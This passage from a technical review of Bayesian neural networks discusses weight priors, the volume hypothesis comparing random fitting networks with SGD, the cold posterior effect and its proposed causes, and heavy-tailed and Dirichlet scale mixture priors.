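N(0, αΣ + εI),

where α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance v, the prior variance is αv + ε, so for a constant direction it is only ε. The other layers keep their isotropic Gaussian prior. The covariance uses the training inputs but not their labels. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of the image patches that a filter covers.

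The table shows accuracy for a Bayesian convolutional network on corrupted MNIST images.

| Corruption | Isotropic Gaussian prior | Data-covariance prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.7% | 58.3% |
| Impulse noise | 90.7% | 96.5% |

For a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the new prior improved robustness to most corruptions and made the Bayesian average competitive with an ensemble of ten networks trained with weight decay.

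The remedy hardly improved the MNIST convolutional network on brighter or foggy images. These corruptions add roughly the same amount to every pixel, which changes a filter's output by that amount times the sum of the filter's weights. A separate prior that keeps this sum near zero helped with both.

The data-covariance prior can also favour the wrong inputs. Izmailov and colleagues tested networks on digits in which ten pixels revealed the class during training but not at test time. These pixels vary a lot in the training data, so the data-covariance prior allows them large weights. A fully connected network reached 87% accuracy with this prior and 91% with the isotropic one.

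### Can the prior explain why networks generalise?

Large networks can fit their training examples in many ways, and only some of them work on new data. The volume hypothesis is the idea that the good solutions occupy much more of weight space than the bad ones, so even a solution picked at random would probably generalise. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the name for a related claim, that relative volume is the main factor besides the loss that determines which networks gradient descent produces.

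One can test the first version by guess and check, which means drawing weights from the prior until a network fits every training example. The result is an exact draw from a Bayesian posterior whose likelihood is equal for all perfect fits and zero for the rest. No optimiser is involved, so any ability to generalise must come from the prior and the architecture.

#### Small samples

Chiang and colleagues reported that such random networks generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed this result largely to poor initial weights for SGD. They collected 2000 small convolutional networks that fitted 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' work, average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check.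 With properly scaled initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The scale made no difference to guess and check, because it does not change a ReLU network's class predictions.

Random networks that fit the training data thus did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, but networks trained with SGD did better still. Greater width increased SGD's advantage and left the accuracy of guess and check almost unchanged. Extra depth made guess and check less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. Guess and check is too slow for large training sets, because random labels match 16 two-class examples about once in 65,000 tries and 32 examples about once in four billion. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples.

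#### A case with a proof

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler task, recovering a low-rank matrix from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. The network represents the matrix as a product of d weight matrices of width k, possibly with a nonlinear function between them.

For example, suppose a 2 by 2 matrix has rank one, with 2s on one diagonal and a 1 on the other. The fourth entry must be 4. A very wide network with a Gaussian prior cannot infer this, because in the Gaussian process limit the four entries of the product of its weight matrices are independent Gaussians, so the three known entries carry no information about the fourth.

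Alexander and colleagues proved that, for linear networks and networks with odd activation functions such as tanh, a network that fits the measurements becomes no more likely to generalise than an arbitrary draw from the prior as the width k grows. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The limit also holds for uniform weights and many other symmetric distributions. Gradient descent does better. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that, with two linear layers and small initial weights, it recovers the hidden matrix under suitable conditions on the measurements.

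Depth has the opposite effect. Each Gaussian matrix in a product stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply, so a product of many matrices is close to rank one. The prior therefore favours the right answer when the target matrix has rank one. For linear networks that rescale the product to a fixed size, Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance that a draw which fits the training data generalises badly shrinks like 1/d. The theorem covers only rank-one targets, which a deep linear prior already favours, so it does not show that depth helps in general.

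The width theorem also keeps the allowed error on the measurements fixed as the width goes to infinity, so it leaves open whether a close enough fit at each width would generalise well.

#### When a small network would be enough

Networks drawn at random from the prior and kept only if they fit the training data should generalise when the prior gives the true function enough probability. Suppose a draw computes the true function with probability p. A function that errs on a fraction e of inputs fits n examples with probability about exp(−en). Once this is much smaller than p, most draws that fit have error below e, so the error of a fitting draw should be at most about log(1/p)/n.

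In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to ReLU networks whose weights are uniform on a bounded interval. If a network of width w and depth d can represent the true function, a random fitting network of width W and depth D has an error of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. The probability p is fairly large because many large networks compute the same function as the small one. A redundant unit does no harm if its connections to the useful units are close to zero, and its other connections can then take almost any value.

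With W = 1000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. The bound still grows with W, so it gives no guarantee when the width grows while the amount of data stays fixed. It is therefore compatible with the failure that Alexander and colleagues proved.

#### More data

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) measured how the comparison changes with more data. Guess and check would take far too long for hundreds of images, so the paper used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through weight space that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must avoid each combination to visit them all equally shows how many networks have that combination. The networks had binary weights (+1 or −1). The table gives test accuracy for the smallest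 of the three architectures, which has 75,958 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training images perfectly.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

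The advantage of gradient descent shrank from about 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The other architectures mostly followed the same pattern, but the deeper one's gap on MNIST grew from 8 points at 300 images to 13 at 600. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this trend reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of E. Yang and colleagues, who used much more data and found that typical networks that fit the data often matched or beat SGD.

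In these experiments, the prior and architecture account for much of the networks' ability to generalise, though gradient descent still adds between 5 and 14 points at 600 images. Binary weights have no scale to choose and no Gaussian shape, so the experiments test architecture's influence more directly than a Gaussian prior's. Peleg and Hein, whose comparison is closer to the Gaussian case, found no major difference between Gaussian and uniform weights for either SGD or guess and check.

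## Cold posteriors and alternative weight priors

Bayes' rule determines how far a set of data should narrow a prior. In neural networks, narrowing the weight distribution further than this often improves predictions, and a poor prior is one possible reason.

Write U(w) = −log p(data | w) − log p(w), so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−U(w)). A cold posterior is instead proportional to

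exp(−U(w)/T), with T below 1.

Dividing the log posterior by the temperature T raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T. With T = 0.1, every training example counts ten times and a Gaussian prior has a tenth of its original variance. As T approaches 0, the posterior concentrates on the most probable weights, which minimize the training loss with weight decay.

Cooling also changes the shape of some priors. A Student-t density with three degrees of freedom is proportional to (1 + w²/3)^(−2). At T = 0.1 the exponent becomes −20, which gives a Student-t distribution with 39 degrees of freedom, so the cooled prior is close to a Gaussian.

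### Why a temperature of 1 should be best

Suppose the true weights are a draw from the prior and the labels follow the likelihood. Given the training data, the next label y at an input x then has the distribution

p(y | x, data) = the average of p(y | x, w) over the posterior.

A forecast q(y) has an expected log loss of −Σ p(y | x, data) log q(y), which is smallest when q equals p, so no temperature other than 1 can give a lower expected log loss. No other temperature can give higher expected accuracy either, because choosing the most probable class under p maximizes it.

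The argument assumes that the prior and likelihood are correct and that inference is exact. Its conclusion holds on average over many draws from the prior, so a cold posterior can still do better on a single data set by chance. If cooling helps reliably, at least one of the three conditions fails.

Wenzel and colleagues checked the argument on data they generated from the prior, using networks with one to three hidden layers of ten units each. Predictions were best at T = 1, as the theory requires.

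### The effect in trained networks

The results differed on real data. Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and of a text network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with a standard Gaussian prior on every weight. They sampled using gradient descent with momentum and added random noise, whose strength sets the temperature T. They averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks for the images and seven for the reviews.

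For the images, accuracy and log loss were much better below T = 0.1 than at T = 1. At T = 1, the averaged networks did worse than a single network trained by SGD, but they did better than it even at T = 0.0001. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Earlier researchers had used cold posteriors too, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues traced one temperature of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, to a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

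They then tested possible causes of the effect. Their sampler passed two accuracy checks, and cold posteriors performed better at every batch size from 32 to 256. The ResNet used data augmentation and batch normalisation, which do not correspond to a proper likelihood. A modified ResNet without such techniques still performed better with a cold posterior, though they call that experiment slightly inconclusive. The text network, which had a proper likelihood, also showed the effect.

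The evidence against the prior was indirect. Changing its variance did not remove the cold-posterior effect, but in fully connected networks the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider. A bad prior could explain this, since its influence should grow with the number of weights, but so could a sampler that has more trouble with larger networks.

### Comparing priors with the same sampler

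If the isotropic Gaussian prior causes the cold posterior effect, a better prior should weaken it. Fortuin and colleagues tested this with priors modelled on the heavy tails and spatial correlations they had measured in trained networks. They used a sampler similar to the one Wenzel and colleagues used, with a step size that rises and falls in cycles. Each chain ran for 60 cycles of 45 epochs and produced 300 sampled networks, and they discarded the first 50. They ran five chains for every combination of temperature, data set, network and prior.

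They compared the isotropic Gaussian prior with three others:

- a Laplace prior
- a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom
- for convolutional networks, a Gaussian prior that correlates the weights within a filter

In the correlated prior, two weights at positions j and j' of the same filter have covariance

σ² exp(−d(j, j')/λ),

where d is the distance between the positions in pixels and λ = 1. Weights in different filters are independent. Adjacent weights then have a correlation of 0.37, and weights in opposite corners of a 3 by 3 filter have one of 0.06. For a patch of uniform brightness, the filter's output has 2.8 times the variance it would have with independent weights, so the prior favours filters that respond to smooth regions.

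The table summarises how well the networks predicted on new images.

| Network and data | Best prior | Effect of cooling with that prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Laplace or Student-t | None, or harmful |
| Convolutional, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Correlated Gaussian, by a small margin | Helps about as much as with the isotropic Gaussian |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Correlated Gaussian | Helps more than with the isotropic Gaussian |

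In the fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed priors had lower error and log loss than the Gaussian at T = 1. Their advantage held except for the Student-t prior on MNIST at low temperatures. Raising T above 1 made predictions worse with every prior, so the best temperature for the heavy-tailed priors was close to 1, as it should be in theory. The pattern stayed the same when Fortuin and colleagues multiplied or divided the prior variance by four, used two or four layers instead of three, or replaced the ReLU activation.

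Heavy-tailed priors also removed the cold posterior effect in convolutional networks, but at T = 1 they predicted only about as well as the other priors. Cooling improved the Gaussian networks and made the heavy-tailed ones worse. The absence of a cold posterior effect is therefore a sign of a good prior only if the predictions at T = 1 are also good.

Correlated priors enlarged the cold posterior effect in the ResNet because they helped mostly at low temperatures. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that ResNets tend to overfit at very low temperatures and that a better prior limits this. A correct prior should have helped most at T = 1, so the result does not support the idea that missing correlations cause the effect in these networks.

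Heavy-tailed priors had mixed effects on uncertainty estimates. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. The fully connected networks with heavy-tailed priors were worse calibrated than those with Gaussian priors on MNIST, but better calibrated on Fashion-MNIST. They were no better at recognising unfamiliar kinds of image on MNIST, and worse on Fashion-MNIST.

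The ResNet results are also less certain than the others. Fortuin and colleagues compared variation between chains with variation within them, using a ratio that should be at most about 1.01 if the chains have explored the same distribution. The small networks mostly met this threshold, but the ResNets reached 1.17 for the posterior density and 1.40 for the prior density, so their samples at T = 1 may not represent the true posterior well.

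On nine small regression problems, T = 1 was best and the choice of prior made little difference. The chains differed widely, with ratios between 1.5 and 2.5, so these results are weak evidence about the exact posterior.

### Explanations that do not involve the weight prior

#### Data augmentation

Engineers usually flip and shift each training image at random, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. In Fortuin and colleagues' ResNets, this data augmentation considerably improved cold posteriors but not the posterior at T = 1. Without augmentation, the gap between T = 1 and lower temperatures almost disappeared.

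Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses every training example at each step. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) report in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* that the cold posterior effect in those experiments came largely from data augmentation.

Augmentation may matter because of how training counts examples. If an image and its mirror image were separate examples, the likelihood would contain a factor for each. Ordinary training averages over the versions and counts the image once, so setting T = 1/2, which doubles the image's weight, would restore the missing factor. But a mirror image is not independent evidence, so the right temperature is unclear. Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the cold posterior effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation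 in a principled Bayesian way. Augmentation also cannot explain the effect on the film reviews.

#### A wrong likelihood

Laurence Aitchison proposed that the usual likelihood is wrong for carefully selected data. Image collections tend to keep only pictures whose labels people agree on. If a model gives a picture a 70% probability of being labelled "cat", the probability that three people independently choose that label is 0.7³ = 0.34, but the usual likelihood counts only one label and uses 0.7. Counting all three labels cubes the likelihood, which is what a temperature of 1/3 does.

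Wenzel and colleagues had doubted that the likelihood was the cause, because the same function works well in ordinary training. This objection to Aitchison's idea is weak, because cubing the likelihood triples the training loss, which doesn't move its minimum except through the influence of weight decay. Success with SGD therefore doesn't show how many times each example should count.

The cold posterior effect can also be tested without augmentation or selected images in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each action, and its errors are the mismatches between successive estimates. Bayesian versions usually assume that these errors are Gaussian. In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found a clear cold posterior effect in such a program on small versions of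 Atari games, even though they had tuned its settings at T = 1. Their statistical tests rejected the Gaussian assumption in all 19 environments they examined.

Van der Vaart and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian likelihood with one fitted to the errors of an already trained network. The posterior at T = 1 beat the most probable weights in most games, but in one game the program learned nothing, and overall it did far worse than with the Gaussian likelihood. They attribute the poor performance to the fitted distribution's sharp peak, which makes the training problem hard to optimise. The experiment is consistent with a wrong likelihood as a cause of the cold posterior effect, but the effect disappeared partly because the most probable weights did much worse.

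#### Approximate inference

Sampling for thousands of epochs per network takes too much computation for most uses, so engineers approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution. Mean-field variational inference uses an independent Gaussian for each weight and fits the means and variances to the posterior. This ignores correlations between weights, which can make cooling useful, as a small calculation shows.

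Suppose 100 weights have standard Gaussian priors and the data determine only their sum, with an error variance of 0.01. Under the true posterior, the sum has a variance of about 0.01, while each weight has a variance of about 0.99, close to its prior variance of 1. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of about 0.0099. It treats the weights as independent, so it gives their sum a variance of about 0.99, roughly 100 times too large. Cooling the approximation to T = 0.01 corrects the variance of the sum.

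The approximation gives far too little uncertainty for the individual weights and far too much for the prediction. Odgers and colleagues reported the same combination in 2026 and showed that cooling can partly correct it. The prior and the likelihood in the example are both right, so a cold posterior effect measured with an approximate method is not necessarily evidence about either.

### How much the prior matters with scalable methods

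Cheng and colleagues compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 10⁻⁷ and ran every combination three times with each of seven methods:

- two mean-field methods
- a linearised Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the most probable weights
- four particle methods, which train several networks together and push them apart, either in their weights or in their outputs

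For a given method and data set, the accuracy curves for the four priors nearly coincided, but the methods differed much more from one another. The mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and gave the worst predictions even at their best temperatures. Results for the Laplace approximation depended on the measure. Particle methods that separate the weights were almost insensitive to temperature, while those that separate the outputs improved slightly at cold temperatures. The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training.

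Cheng and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose the inference method and tune the temperature before working on simple prior families. The evidence supports that advice for these methods, but it does not show that the prior is unimportant for Bayesian networks in general.

All four priors treat the weights as independent, so the study did not test correlated Gaussian priors, which had helped Fortuin and colleagues' ResNets. Cheng and colleagues also used only convolutional networks and ResNets. Fortuin and colleagues had found that heavy-tailed priors improved fully connected networks but not those two types, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

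The methods may also mask the prior's influence. A mean-field method approximates the posterior with independent Gaussians whatever the prior, and Fortuin and colleagues had already found that the prior had little effect on mean-field ResNets. At very low temperatures, every method concentrates near the most probable weights, where the prior acts only as a penalty during training. Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's scale fixed and tuned the training settings on validation accuracy separately for each prior and temperature, which could have reduced some of the differences between priors.

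They left out data augmentation, so it cannot have caused the cold posterior effect they observed. In the mean-field methods, the most likely cause is the approximation, since Fortuin and colleagues' more accurate sampler showed almost no effect in ResNets without augmentation.

### A theoretical case for heavy tails

Experiments on a few data sets cannot show whether heavy-tailed priors learn well in general. Castillo and Egels proved that they can, for regression with noisy observations of an unknown function. In a simple version of their prior, every weight is

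w = σ_n ζ, with σ_n = exp(−(log n)^(2+2δ)),

where n is the number of observations, δ is a small positive number and ζ has a power-law tail, as a Cauchy variable does. The network has about √n units per layer and a depth slightly greater than log n.

With 1000 observations and δ close to zero, the scale σ_n is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, so nearly every weight is negligible under the prior. But the posterior can still make a few weights large, because the Cauchy prior has heavy tails. The prior probability that a single weight exceeds 1 in magnitude is about 10⁻²¹, a log-probability of about −48. Under a Gaussian of the same scale, the log-probability would be about −10⁴¹, which no realistic amount of data could overcome. The heavy tails thus softly select weights, without a separate search over which ones to switch off.

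The theorem says how fast the posterior closes in on the true function. For a function of d variables that has β bounded derivatives, the typical error falls like

n^(−β/(2β + d)),

apart from logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions. With β = 2 and d = 10, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. If the function is a chain of simpler functions that each depend on only two variables, the rate depends on two instead of ten, and eight times as much data is enough.

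The prior achieves these rates even though it does not depend on β or the structure of the function. This is the theorem's main contribution, since earlier guarantees usually required an architecture tuned to the unknown smoothness or an extra prior over architectures. Castillo and Egels proved the same rate for a mean-field approximation built from heavy-tailed distributions.

The proof does not explain cold posteriors, because it raises the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives the data less influence, whereas cooling gives the data more. For the standard posterior, Castillo and Egels prove a result only when the model also includes a particular prior on the noise variance, though they conjecture that this prior is unnecessary.

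The theorem does not imply that Gaussian priors fail, either. Kong and Kim showed in 2024 that Gaussian weights can adapt to unknown smoothness if the network's width is also random. Laplace priors fall outside the theorem because their tails are too light to meet its conditions. The theorem therefore supports priors with power-law tails and a tiny scale, which differ considerably from the Laplace-like histograms of trained weights.

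### Priors that share a variance budget

A heavy-tailed prior can also reflect the layout of a network. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the weight from input k to hidden unit j the distribution

w_jk ~ N(0, τ² λ_j² ξ_jk), with ξ_j1 + … + ξ_jp = 1,

where p is the number of inputs. The scale τ applies to the whole layer and λ_j to one unit. The shares ξ_jk divide the unit's variance among its inputs and follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for random proportions. Given the scales, every weight is an independent Gaussian, but the shares make the weights compete. If one input receives more variance, the others receive less.

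The Dirichlet distribution's concentration parameter α controls how unequally the inputs share the variance. With p inputs, the sum of the squared shares averages (α + 1)/(pα + 1). For ten inputs and α = 0.1, this is 0.55, about the same as if two inputs shared the variance equally. For α = 10 it is 0.11, close to an equal split among all ten.

Because the scales τ and λ_j are themselves heavy-tailed, some weights could become so large that sampling breaks down. Arnstad and colleagues therefore replace λ_j² with

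c²λ_j²/(c² + τ²λ_j²),

which keeps the variance of every weight below c².

They tested the prior on networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, which are small enough for an accurate sampler. In one simulated problem, only five of ten inputs affected the output. With 100 training examples, the root-mean-square error was 2.60 for a Gaussian prior, 2.08 for a horseshoe prior and 1.89 for the better of two Dirichlet priors. The noise alone gives an error of about 1. With 500 examples, the errors were 1.15, 1.11 and 1.11, so the prior mattered mainly when data were scarce.

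The Dirichlet priors had a clearer advantage when Arnstad and colleagues deleted small weights. In networks that predict the age of abalone (a kind of sea snail), the error with one Dirichlet prior stayed nearly constant until they had deleted about 90% of the weights from each sampled network. With the Gaussian and horseshoe priors, the error began to rise at 40–50%.

Arnstad and colleagues present the prior partly as a response to cold posteriors, but their main experiments did not vary the temperature, so it is unknown whether the prior weakens the effect. Its behaviour in large networks is also unknown.

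### Is it sound to copy trained weights?

Fortuin and colleagues justify their method as a rough form of expectation maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between inferring the weights under the current prior and refitting the prior to those weights. They did one round by hand, using SGD in place of the inference step, and took only the general shape of the prior from the trained weights.

Taking only the prior's shape from weights found by optimisation was wise, because those weights give a poor estimate of its scale. Suppose there are many tasks with one weight each, the true weights have variance 1, and each task's weight is estimated from its data with error variance 1. The fitted weights then have variance 2. If a researcher uses 2 as the prior variance, finds the most probable weights, and repeats the process with the variance of those weights, the variance falls to 0.89, then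 to 0.44, and eventually to zero. Expectation maximisation also adds each weight's posterior variance, so its estimates fall to 1.56, then to 1.35, and converge to 1.

The shape of the trained-weight histogram can also be a misleading guide to the prior, because its tails partly reflect SGD's step size and batch size. In a very wide network, the histogram may mostly reproduce the random initialisation. A prior should describe which weights are plausible for the task, regardless of which algorithm finds them.

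Fortuin and colleagues' own results show that weight histograms are an unreliable guide to choosing a prior. The weights of their convolutional network for MNIST had heavy tails, like those of the fully connected one, but heavy-tailed priors helped only the fully connected network. The spatial correlations were a better guide. Arnstad and colleagues ask whether a prior should imitate the heavy tails that training produces or counteract them, which one cannot tell from the histograms alone.

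Another risk is using the same data both to choose the prior and to compute the posterior. Fortuin and colleagues consider the risk small because they copied only the family of distributions. Van der Vaart and colleagues avoided it more thoroughly by learning the prior on other tasks.

One study trained ordinary Q-learning networks on a collection of environments and found weights with heavier tails than a Gaussian, close to a Laplace distribution. It then fitted a flexible 11-parameter curve to each layer's weights, leaving out the Atari-like games kept for testing. The resulting prior still treats the weights of a layer as i.i.d., but its shape comes from the other environments.

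On the test games at T = 1, a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation as the tuned Gaussian scored significantly higher. The learned prior scored higher still, and in three games it nearly matched the most probable weights. Changing the prior made little difference at T = 0, so the gain came from better averaging over the posterior, not from a better penalty. The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 128 units. Fortuin and colleagues had also found heavy-tailed priors useful for fully connected networks.
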